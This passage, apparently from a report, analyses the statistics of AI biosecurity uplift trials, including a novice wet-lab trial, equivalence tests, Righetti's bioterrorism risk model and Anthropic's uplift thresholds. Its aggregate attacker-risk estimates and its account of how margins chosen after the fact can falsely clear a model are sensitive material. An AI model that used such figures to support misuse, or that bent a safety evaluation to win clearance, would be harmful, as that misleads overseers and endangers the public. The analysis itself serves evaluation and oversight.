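Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. There are three ways to treat several tasks in such a model:

- **No pooling** estimates the effect on each task separately. This makes no assumption that the tasks are alike, but the estimates for tasks with few successes are very uncertain.
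- **Complete pooling** assumes that the model has the same effect on every task. This gives a more precise estimate, but the assumption is probably false.
- **Partial pooling** lets each task have its own effect but assumes that the effects cluster around a common average. The data determine both the average and how widely the effects vary, and each task's estimate then moves towards the average.

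In a simple version, the adjusted estimate for a task is:

adjusted estimate = w × (the task's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average across tasks), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the task's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks. A noisy estimate has a large s and therefore a small w, so it moves further towards the average.

If τ is 0.4 on the log odds ratio scale, the average odds ratio across the five tasks is about 1.39. For cloning, the observed odds ratio is 0.82 and s is 0.43, which gives a weight of 0.46 and an adjusted odds ratio of about 1.09. The apparent disadvantage becomes a slight advantage because the other four tasks had odds ratios above 1. The estimate for cell culture is more precise, so it changes less, from 1.79 to about 1.61.

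Hong and colleagues used a more elaborate model that also estimates each participant's skill, which matters because the same people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each core task were independent, only about 1% of the internet group would have completed all three, but 6.6% did.

For the core sequence, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. The probability of any benefit is 78%. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability of benefit.

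The estimate for the core sequence therefore rose from 0.79 to 1.32, although nobody else had completed it. The increase comes from the results on the separate tasks and from the assumption that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others. The data provide little evidence for or against this assumption. When the researchers compared how well their models predicted held-out results, the version with pooling scored −309.0 and the equivalent version without it scored −310.8, a gap too small to favour either.

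The pooled analysis was also post hoc. The researchers chose it after seeing the data, because so few people had succeeded. Different data might have led them to a different analysis, such as one that left out the pipetting warm-up, which is not part of the core sequence. The pooled analysis therefore lacks the known false-alarm rate that a test fixed in advance has when its assumptions hold.

Hong and colleagues reduce this problem by labelling the analysis as post hoc, publishing their code and reporting four versions of the model. The versions broadly agree on the pooled effect but differ on individual tasks. The estimate of 1.42 is therefore reasonable for planning the next trial, but it is not a confirmed finding.

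### No substantial help, or modest help poorly measured

Hong and colleagues conclude that models did not substantially increase completion of complex procedures but were associated with a modest benefit. People can quote either half, but the data do not support both equally well.

The evidence for "no substantial help" is strong if "substantial" means a gain as large as the planners and forecasters expected. If the true completion rate for the core tasks were 27% among novices with models, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes both the 21.6-point gain in the plan and the 15-point gap between the median forecasts. Whether a gain of just under 7 points would matter depends on the equivalence margin, which a superiority trial does not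 have to set.

The same evidence is much weaker against a doubling of the success rate, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. If each hypothesis uses its best-fitting base rate, the observed counts are about 2.6 times as probable if models add nothing as if they double the success rate. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 28%.

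The main result is very weak evidence against "modest help", because the counts favour no effect over a 1.4-fold increase by only about 1.4 to 1. The positive evidence for modest help is also limited. It comes mostly from cell culture and from overlapping measures of progress, and even the pooled statistical model gives a 22% probability that the AI models provided no benefit on the core sequence. Modest help is still the better guess, but the trial has established only that these AI models did not produce a very large gain for these users in eight weeks.

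METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation, published a co-author's argument that the trial was still very informative because it surprised most experts and helped to settle how much novices can do without AI. The low success rate in the internet group supports the second point, even though the comparison between groups had little power. However, the trial did not change opinions much. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, before and after revealing the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

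### Trials with newer models

No hands-on trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues came out in December 2025, but it used OpenAI's older o1 model. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. They think such trials could find greater uplift, because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants.

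Recent tests have instead examined models working without novices. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. A model that does well on such tests may still not help novices much. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but access to o3 and similar models did not produce the large gain in novices' laboratory performance that forecasters expected.

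Hands-on trials are slow compared with model releases. According to METR, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The METR article proposes about two trials a year, each covering several models, with benchmarks for models released between trials. It describes skilled staff as a greater obstacle than money, since most of the costs are fixed and adding another model to a trial is easy.

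A repeat of the 2025 trial would probably detect a large improvement but not a gradual one. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If the internet group's success rate stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would almost never detect the difference in 2026. The METR article gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy, and the same design would detect an uplift of that size about four times in five.

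## Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

A trial that can detect a 15-point uplift is designed to find uplift, and showing that uplift is absent takes a different test. Such a test was developed in drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that its product reaches the bloodstream to about the same extent as the original. For years, the usual method was to test for a difference, find none, and check that the study had an estimated 80% power to detect a difference large enough to matter.

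In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), showed that the power approach gives illogical answers. In Schuirmann's example, two drugs count as equivalent if their average blood levels differ by less than 20 units. Suppose a small study finds a difference of 10 units with a standard error of 6. The difference is not significant and the estimated power is above 80%, so the drugs pass. If a more precise study finds the same difference with a standard error of 2, the difference is significant and the drugs fail, even though this study gives much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

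People who used the power approach also misjudged its error rate. Many thought the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence was at most 5%, the significance level, and others thought it was 20%, which is one minus the power. Schuirmann calculated that the maximum was 6% with 12 subjects and 9.6% with about 42, and that it approaches 20% as studies grow. The same problems affect any claim that an AI model gives no uplift because the difference was not significant and the trial had 80% power.

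### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's preferred procedure starts from the hypothesis that the difference is too large and splits it into two parts. Either the true difference is at or below −M, or it is at or above +M, where M is the margin. If d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, the two test statistics are:

lower test = (d + M)/SE

upper test = (d − M)/SE

At the 5% level, the lower test rejects its hypothesis if the result is 1.645 or more, and the upper test does so if the result is −1.645 or less. Small studies use a slightly larger cut-off from the t-distribution. Researchers conclude that the treatments are equivalent only if both tests reject.

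This procedure removes the paradox. In the less precise study, the observed difference of 10 units is 1.67 standard errors below the 20-unit limit, less than the 1.81 required for a study of that size, so the drugs fail the equivalence test. In the more precise study, the difference is 5 standard errors below the limit, so they pass.

Running both tests at the 5% level gives at most a 5% chance of falsely declaring equivalence, not 10%. The true difference cannot be both below −M and above +M, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. A false declaration of equivalence requires rejecting that true hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time.

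Both conditions can also be checked with a single confidence interval. Rearranging them gives d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −M and d + 1.645 × SE ≤ M. The left-hand sides are the two ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% outside at each end. The tests therefore show equivalence at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% interval lies inside the margins. Using a 95% interval instead is the same as running each test at the 2.5% level.

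The procedure spread slowly outside drug research. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Lakens illustrates equivalence testing with a replication of a study in which seeing organic food had made people's moral judgements harsher. On a seven-point scale, the replication's control group averaged 5.25 and its organic-food group 5.22. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the replication excluded an effect that large in either direction.

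### Why misuse claims usually need only the upper side

Lakens notes that one of the two tests would have been enough in that example, because the original claim concerned only harsher judgements. Most claims about misuse are one-sided in the same way. A developer who reports that a model gives no meaningful help with a dangerous task has to rule out a large gain. The developer does not have to rule out that the model makes novices worse at the task, because that would not make the model more dangerous. The evaluator therefore needs only the upper test, which is a non-inferiority test.

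The term "non-inferiority" comes from trials that test whether a new drug is not much less effective than an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that such a trial does not aim to show that the two drugs are equivalent, since the new one may well be better. The guidance covers effectiveness and explicitly excludes safety.

A closer parallel to a misuse trial is the "non-inferior safety" trial, described in the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation period ended in May 2026. Such a trial compares a drug with another drug, a placebo or no treatment to show that it does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of a side effect. In a misuse trial, access to the model corresponds to the drug, the internet-only group to the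 untreated group, and success at the dangerous task to the side effect.

Both agencies use a 95% interval, so the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority is at most 2.5%. The FDA says it is cautious because a false conclusion would put an ineffective drug on the market. An evaluator who might wrongly clear a dangerous model has at least as much reason to be strict.

### The wet-lab counts under a non-inferiority test

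Hong and colleagues reported no margin for their wet-lab trial, but its counts (4 of 77 with models, 5 of 76 without) are enough to run a non-inferiority test. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with models. Newcombe's method builds an interval for the difference from a separate interval for each group, and it works better with small counts than the simple normal formula. It gives a 90% interval of −8.3 to +5.4 points and a 95% interval of −9.9 to +6.9 points. For the ratio of the two success rates, the corresponding upper bounds are about 2.2 and 2.6.

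| Margin | At the 5% level (upper bounds +5.4 points, 2.2 times) | At the 2.5% level (upper bounds +6.9 points, 2.6 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 10 points | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rise of 5 points | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Fivefold increase | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2.5-fold increase | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Doubling | Not excluded | Not excluded |

The trial therefore supports the claim that these models did not raise the completion rate by 10 points, even at the regulators' stricter level, but it does not rule out a doubling. The result for the 5-point margin is close at the 5% level, where the simple normal formula would put the upper bound at 4.9 points and reverse the conclusion. The trial had only nine successes in total, so a conclusion that depends on the choice of formula is unreliable.

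The table shows that, at the 2.5% level, the data exclude a rise of 10 percentage points but not a 2.5-fold increase, although the two are about equal at the observed base rate of 6.6%. This is possible because the base rate is uncertain. If the true rate without models were only 3.3%, a 2.5-fold increase would bring it to about 8.3%, a gain of only 5 points, and the observed counts would not be very surprising. An evaluator therefore has to choose whether to define the margin in percentage points or as a ratio, as well as how large to make it.

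The evaluator also has to make both choices before seeing the results. The FDA's test compares the upper bound with a margin "specified in advance". Someone who has already seen an upper bound of 6.9 points can choose a margin of 7 and declare the models safe, or choose 5 and declare that the trial failed to clear them. An evaluator who chooses the margin this way can always get the preferred verdict, so the test no longer limits false reassurance to 2.5%.

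The European Medicines Agency warns that a margin fixed in advance may no longer be appropriate if the comparison group does not perform as expected. Hong and colleagues planned for a base rate of 18.8%, at which a 10-point margin would have allowed the models to increase the success rate by about half. At the lower rate they observed, the same margin would have allowed the models to more than double it.

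### How many people a non-inferiority trial needs

For a margin in percentage points, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (M − u)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the true success rates without and with the model, u is the true uplift (p₁ − p₀), and M is the margin. As before, z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Power has a different meaning in this test. If the model gives no uplift, a trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of M or more.

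With a base rate of 10% and no true uplift, a 10-point margin requires 6.18 × 0.18/0.01, or about 112 people in each group. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to about 446. The table adds two variations.

| Test and true uplift (base rate 10%) | 10-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Upper side only, no uplift | 112 | 446 |
| Both sides, no uplift | 155 | 617 |
| Upper side only, true uplift of 2 points | 189 | 1,344 |

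Testing both sides takes more people because a model that makes no difference has to pass two tests. To pass both 80% of the time, it can fail each only 10% of the time, which raises z₂ to 1.28. Lakens gives the same adjustment for differences between averages. Testing only the upper side at the regulators' 2.5% level raises the number of people needed from 112 to about 142.

The last row shows the biggest problem in planning such a trial. A model that adds 2 points is well within a 5-point margin, but the trial has to distinguish 2 from 5 instead of 0 from 5, which takes about three times as many people. A developer who assumes that a model gives no help may therefore run a trial much too small to show that a slightly helpful model is within the margin.

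The required sample size also depends on the base rate, and the direction of the effect depends on whether the margin is a fixed number of percentage points or a ratio. At the planned base rate of 18.8%, the wet-lab trial would have needed about 189 people in each group to have 80% power to exclude a 10-point rise. At the observed 6.6%, it needed only about 76, almost exactly the number it had. The low success rate left the trial with little power to detect a doubling, but made it easier to exclude a rise of a fixed number of points. If the margin is a doubling instead, the same drop in base rate raises the required number from roughly 110 in each group to about 365.

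### Whether the trial could have found a difference

If the wet-lab tasks had been so hard that nobody in either group finished, the formula would have given a 95% upper bound of +4.8 points (0 successes among 77 people and 0 among 76). The trial would then have excluded even a 5-point rise. That conclusion would be correct for those tasks under those conditions, but it would not show how much the models could help people with achievable tasks.

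Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect a difference, if one exists, **assay sensitivity**. US regulations have required drug makers to address it since 1985, because two drugs can produce similar results either when both work or when neither does. A non-inferiority trial that finds no difference has not shown that it could detect one, unlike a superiority trial that finds a difference. The European Medicines Agency adds that poor assay sensitivity makes treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of falsely declaring non-inferiority, but not of falsely declaring superiority.

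Non-inferiority drug trials usually lack a placebo group, since it is often unethical to withhold a treatment that works. The most direct remedy is a trial with three groups (the new drug, the established drug and a placebo), so that researchers can check whether the established drug beats the placebo as it has before. A misuse trial already has an untreated group, the people with only the internet, but it usually lacks a group with help of proven value, such as a detailed written protocol or an expert tutor. If people with a tutor did no better than people with only the internet, the trial could hardly have detected help from a model.

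The wet-lab trial had no such third group, but it offers some indirect evidence. In the internet group, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95 (p = 0.02). That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the cell culture task could detect differences in ability. Hong and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for the later tasks because too few people succeeded at them.

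Cell culture, the task with the best evidence of assay sensitivity, is also where the models appeared to help. The success rate was 13.6 points higher with models, with a 95% interval of about −2 to +28 points by Newcombe's method. The upper limit is far above 10 points, so a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin fails, and the trial does not exclude meaningful uplift on this task. The trial does exclude a 10-point rise on the full sequence, but it shows little ability to detect smaller benefits there.

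The full-sequence result is still evidence against a large gain for these novices. The sequence was close to impossible for them but would be less so for people with more time or skill, so it is unclear how far the result extends to those people.

### Equivalence tests in AI research

Researchers have begun to use equivalence tests on AI models, though mainly in studies without human users. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models behave less safely inside a scaffold, which is software that makes a model work in several steps or divides a task among several copies of it. The study scored 60,112 responses from six models, comparing three scaffolds with direct use on four benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, flattery of users and needless refusals. Gringras registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points before collecting the data.

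Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but their 90% intervals (−1.19 to −0.30 and −1.37 to −0.28) lay inside the margin. These two scaffolds probably do affect the average, but by less than Gringras had decided would matter. The third scaffold, which breaks a question into parts and often drops the answer options, lowered the average by 7.3 points.

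The results were less consistent on individual benchmarks, where only 4 of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use met the test for equivalence. One of the 8 that did not was the third scaffold's effect on flattery, an improvement of 0.4 points that was far from statistically significant. A conventional analysis would probably have reported "no effect", but the data did not rule out a difference of 2 points. Even equivalence on average would not have meant that each model was unaffected, because on the same questions one model's score fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8.

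A second study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), avoids choosing a margin. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. He measured the chance that a model's answers would rank an altered run above an unaltered one, where guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the result was about 50.07%.

Ferrara calculated the tightest margin that the data could support instead of testing a single margin. At the 5% level, the data exclude an advantage over guessing of 0.11 percentage points, but not one of 0.10 points (p = 0.081). The same calculation for the wet-lab trial gives a margin of 5.4 points, the upper bound of the 90% interval. Researchers can legitimately report this margin even after seeing the data, because doing so doesn't require a judgment about what size of effect would matter. Readers can compare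 it with a margin of their own, but someone has to choose that margin before the result can justify a decision. Ferrara argues that no monitoring system could use an advantage as small as a tenth of a point.

It is easy to read too much into the precision of that bound, because all 11,216 pairs came from just two of the eight models. The set of tests that covered all eight had only 508 usable pairs, and its interval was nearly 20 times as wide. The result also depends on how Ferrara scored answers that the software could not read. An equivalence test does not account for doubtful scoring decisions, only for chance variation between samples. Counting the unreadable answers as showing no sign of detection, instead of dropping those pairs, moved the estimate by 32 times its own size and reversed its sign.

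Ferrara's study is stronger on assay sensitivity. Ferrara trained a copy of one model to report this kind of change, and the copy correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones under the same scoring system. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity also detected the changes, with 95.8% accuracy for one model and 75% for another. The information was therefore present, and the test could register a model that reported it, so the null result is unlikely to be due to an insensitive test.

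It is unclear whether anyone has published a misuse trial designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence. RAND's 2024 study, the Los Alamos pilot and the 2025 wet-lab trial were not designed this way. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticises them for small samples and missing control groups. It recommends following any non-significant result with an equivalence test against limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference".

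Their example of an effect large enough to cause concern is a fivefold increase in performance. The wet-lab trial already excludes an increase that large. If the base rate is 10%, a model that raised the success rate to just under 50% would still pass a test with a fivefold margin.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern (the margin), because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. In a trial that large, the choice of null hypothesis makes little difference. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 95% power, the margin must be about 3.29 standard errors. A non-significant estimate is less than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so it is more than 1.645 standard errors below the margin, which is enough to exclude uplift as large as the margin. With a 10% base rate and a 10-point margin, this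 takes roughly 195 people in each group. If the standard error is larger than planned, a non-significant result may not exclude the margin, so the evaluator still has to test against the margin.

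## Choosing the margin and the baseline

With a wide enough margin, almost any trial can show that meaningful uplift is absent. The counts from the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues exclude a fivefold increase in the success rate but not a doubling. Whether they support "no meaningful uplift" therefore depends on how much uplift would matter and what baseline it is measured against. Someone has to choose both, because the data cannot determine them.

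### Ways to set a margin

The simplest method is to set the margin as a fraction of the scoring scale. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) did this for Amazon in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, requiring a gain of at least 10% of a metric's range. Evaluators can set such a margin in advance for any kind of score, but the length of a scale has no particular connection with danger. If the score is a plan's estimated chance of success, rises from 2% to 12% and from 50% to 60% both cover a tenth of the scale, although the first multiplies the chance by six.

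Evaluators can also ask experts what size of uplift would change their minds about a release. The 15-point uplift that METR's article gave as relevant to policy is a judgement of this kind. Gupta and colleagues set some of their other thresholds in discussion with specialists, for example that at least 10% of sampled conversations should reach expert level. Experts can take account of things that no scoring scale captures. But nobody can check a figure unless the experts explain how they chose it, and a different panel might have chosen another.

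A worse method is to let the budget determine the margin. The evaluators work out the smallest uplift that the trial they can afford could exclude, and use that as the margin. At a base rate of 10%, a trial with 20 people in each group has about an 80% chance of excluding a 24-point uplift if the AI model gives no help. With a 24-point margin, a model that raised the success rate from 10% to 33% would count as harmless. The same method would give a 5-point margin for a trial with 446 people in each group, so smaller trials get more lenient margins even though the danger is the same. If a trial cannot exclude a margin that the evaluators set on other grounds, it cannot support a claim of absence.

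In the remaining method, evaluators decide how much extra risk is tolerable, estimate how risk rises with uplift, and set the margin at the uplift that would produce that much extra risk. This gives a reason for the margin, but it requires estimates of things that nobody has observed.

### The GovAI risk model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is a detailed public attempt at such a calculation. It covers only the threat of an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starting an epidemic, defined as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The calculation multiplies six inputs, four of which differ between groups of people. The arrows in the table show how Righetti changes these four for a future AI system that gives substantial help.

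| Input | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

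The other two inputs are a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it does. Righetti drew the estimates from population statistics, past terrorist plots, rates of comparable crimes, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters.

In a randomised trial, the future system has to raise the share of graduates who complete a virus-production procedure within three months by 10 percentage points. It also has to help graduates write attack plans that average 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 study.

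Without the system, 1% of the 20 million graduates could do the laboratory work, and 26% of those could overcome the other obstacles, which leaves 52,000 people. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, the annual chance of an attempt is about 0.16%. A fifth of that, 0.03%, is this group's contribution to the annual chance of an epidemic. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.16%, close to the 0.15% that Righetti obtained by simulation. With the future system, the same calculation gives 1.1%, compared with 1.05% in the simulation, and Righetti's estimate of annual deaths rises from 2,000 to 14,000.

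The number of capable people grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk at the start and their success rate only doubles.

Most of the increase in risk comes from assumptions rather than from the trial result. If the graduates' success rate rises from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the annual risk rises to 0.47%, and this rise is about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from assuming that the system would also help PhDs and other people, and that more people would try once success looked easier. Without the second assumption, the full increase would be slightly more than half as large. The planning test doesn't change the numbers, because Righetti assumes that better planning is offset by the lower natural ability of the people who newly become capable.

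Willingness to attack is also the input with the weakest evidence. Righetti's 90% range for graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a factor of 100. The effect of willingness also depends on capability. Estimated deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to 1 per million, but exceed 100,000 if both rise.

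The death figures appear to be medians of the simulations. A few simulated outcomes are far worse than the rest, so the average is well above the median, and about four times as high if the results are roughly log-normal (symmetrical on a logarithmic scale). A decision based on expected deaths should use the average.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the calculation. Their median estimates of the annual risk were 0.1% without the system and 0.6% with it. These are close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had read a draft containing the original estimates, so the agreement is not independent. Some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

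To get a margin, an evaluator can run the calculation in reverse. With everything else unchanged, each extra percentage point of success among graduates adds about 0.03 points to the annual risk of an epidemic. Someone prepared to accept at most a doubling of today's risk would therefore set the margin at about 5 points. The 95% upper bound from the wet-lab trial, 6.9 points, would fail that test. (The comparison is only a rough one, since the trial used harmless stand-in tasks and had a base rate of 6.6% rather than 1%.)

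Righetti's own 10-point figure marks a level at which targeted safeguards would probably be necessary, so an evaluator who wants to report that meaningful uplift is absent needs a smaller margin. The margin should be smaller still if the AI model could also help larger groups or states, which the calculation leaves out.

### Ratios and differences as measures of risk

The number of additional successful attackers equals the absolute difference in success rates multiplied by the number of people who try. In Righetti's calculation, tripling graduates' success rate from 1% to 3% adds about 0.06 points to the annual risk, while tripling PhDs' rate from 20% to 60% adds about 0.24 points. But a 10-point rise adds five times as much risk among graduates as among PhDs, because there are many more graduates. To estimate the extra harm, an evaluator therefore needs the absolute difference, the size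 of the group and how willing its members are to attack.

A ratio is the better scale when the tolerable risk is relative, such as "no more than double today's". If every would-be attacker becomes twice as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, the risk doubles regardless of how many would-be attackers there are. The evaluator therefore does not have to estimate that number, which is the least certain input.

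A ratio may also carry over better from an easy test to a hard real task. Suppose an AI model raises success on a simplified task from 20% to 40%, and the success rate on the real task without the model is 1%. With the model, the real success rate would be 21% if the 20-point gain carried over, but 2% if the doubling did. The second estimate is usually more plausible, but the evaluator should say that it is still a guess.

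Ratios work badly when the base rate is close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio as the main measure of uplift and treat an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI, as a sign that the model has created a new capability. But one success among 100 people with a model and none among 100 with only the internet also gives an infinite ratio, and one lucky success in the internet group would have reduced it to 1.

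### Anthropic's multiples

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives two thresholds for how much a model helps novices obtain biological weapons. Anthropic believed that at least a fivefold uplift in a "real-world" trial would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 repeats both figures. To claim that a model provides no dangerous uplift, evaluators have to meet the 2.8 threshold, because a result between 2.8 and 5 doesn't establish that the risk is either acceptable or significant.

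Anthropic attributes the figures to "further threat analysis" and says it uses a probabilistic model to translate test results into real-world uplift. The cards do not give that model's inputs or say how much risk each multiple represents, so outsiders cannot check the multiples the way they can check Righetti's calculation.

In the trials, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (2.53 times). Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need the company's stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, but could not rule out that Opus 4 did.

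Although 2.53 is below 2.8, the decision on Opus 4 makes statistical sense. Anthropic reports each average with a spread of 11 to 13 points. Even if these spreads are standard deviations, which is the most favourable reading, the 95% interval for Opus 4 is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times, which includes 2.8. On the same reading, the upper bound for Sonnet 4 is about 2.5, which is below 2.8. Anthropic's policy at the time also put the burden of proof on showing absence, because it required stricter safeguards for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

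Applying the multiples to these scores is harder to defend. Five times 25% is 125%, so no AI model could have reached the fivefold threshold. Anthropic calls it conservative to use real-world multiples for a written exercise, because such an exercise leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. That is reasonable if written exercises exaggerate uplift, but a score that cannot exceed 100% also limits how much uplift the trial can show.

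The measured uplift also depends on the scoring guide. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Deloitte's updated guide reduced it to 1.53. If the old guide had raised Opus 4's uplift by the same proportion, that uplift would have been about 3.5 times. These figures can't be read as ratios of successes, since every participant's plan contained critical failures.

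The next table applies the published figures to success rates to show how much the choice of scale matters. Each entry is the success rate needed with an AI model for the uplift to reach the corresponding published figure.

| Published figure | Base rate 1% | Base rate 6.6% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points (Righetti) | 11% | 16.6% | 35% |
| 15 points (METR) | 16% | 21.6% | 40% |
| 2.8 times (Anthropic) | 2.8% | 18.5% | 70% |
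| 5 times (Anthropic; Vaccaro and colleagues) | 5% | 33% | Impossible |

At a base rate of 1%, even the fivefold figure is stricter than 10 points, because it is a rise of only 4 points, but it can never be reached at a base rate of 25%, because it would exceed 100%. The middle column uses the wet-lab trial's base rate. The trial's 95% upper bounds, 6.9 points and 2.6 times, are below all four figures, so by the standards these organisations have published, it excluded worrying uplift on its full sequence of tasks. However, tasks this hard might not have been able to reveal a smaller benefit.

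Anthropic's multiples no longer seem to have much influence on its risk decisions. *Section 2* of a set of third-party notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card describes a policy, adopted in February 2026, that puts less weight on fixed thresholds and more on overall judgements of risk. Anthropic's risk report from the same month describes its concern in words, as uplift well beyond the public internet that could raise novices to the level of experts. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026), Anthropic has since judged that Claude Mythos and Fable 5 meet its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the one for novel weapons. The 2.8 figure therefore no longer has a claim of absence to support for those models. Anthropic calls the uplift from the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 "limited", but says this judgement is uncertain.

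### Choosing the baseline

The size of an uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends the internet as the baseline because it is the most easily accessible alternative. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic specified the tools available in 2023 as the baseline. Uplift measured against a fixed baseline like this counts everything AI has added since, including help people could get from other developers' models.

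A baseline that includes older or openly available models measures how much one new release adds. If anyone can already download a model that is nearly as useful, withholding the new one prevents little harm. Anthropic's risk report calls the risk that one release adds the "marginal" risk, and distinguishes it from the "absolute" risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Both figures are necessary, because if each developer compares its model only with its competitors' models, all of them can correctly report negligible marginal uplift while the absolute risk is large.

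Human experts are a suitable baseline when the question is whether AI can replace scarce expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes an assessment of whether the model can stand in for expert researchers or substantially speed up their work on novel weapons. An expert baseline is less useful for ruling out help to novices, who can benefit from an adviser far below expert level. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gives uplift to novices, even though the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

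### How small findings add up

Developers often compare a new model with their previous one. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but a series of such comparisons can hide a large total change.

Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with only the internet and that each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.4. The evaluators use a 10-point margin and compare each model only with the previous one.

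| Model | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Gain over the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points (1.4 times) |
| Second | 9.8% | 2.8 points | 4.8 points (2.0 times) |
| Third | 13.7% | 3.9 points | 8.7 points (2.7 times) |
| Fourth | 19.2% | 5.5 points | 14.2 points (3.8 times) |
| Fifth | 26.9% | 7.7 points | 21.9 points (5.4 times) |

Each model is within the margin of its predecessor, but the fourth exceeds the internet baseline by more than the margin, and the fifth exceeds it by more than twice the margin. Significance tests between successive models would not reliably detect the trend either. With 100 people in each group, each test would be significant only about 15% to 36% of the time, but a direct comparison between the fifth model and the internet would almost always be significant.

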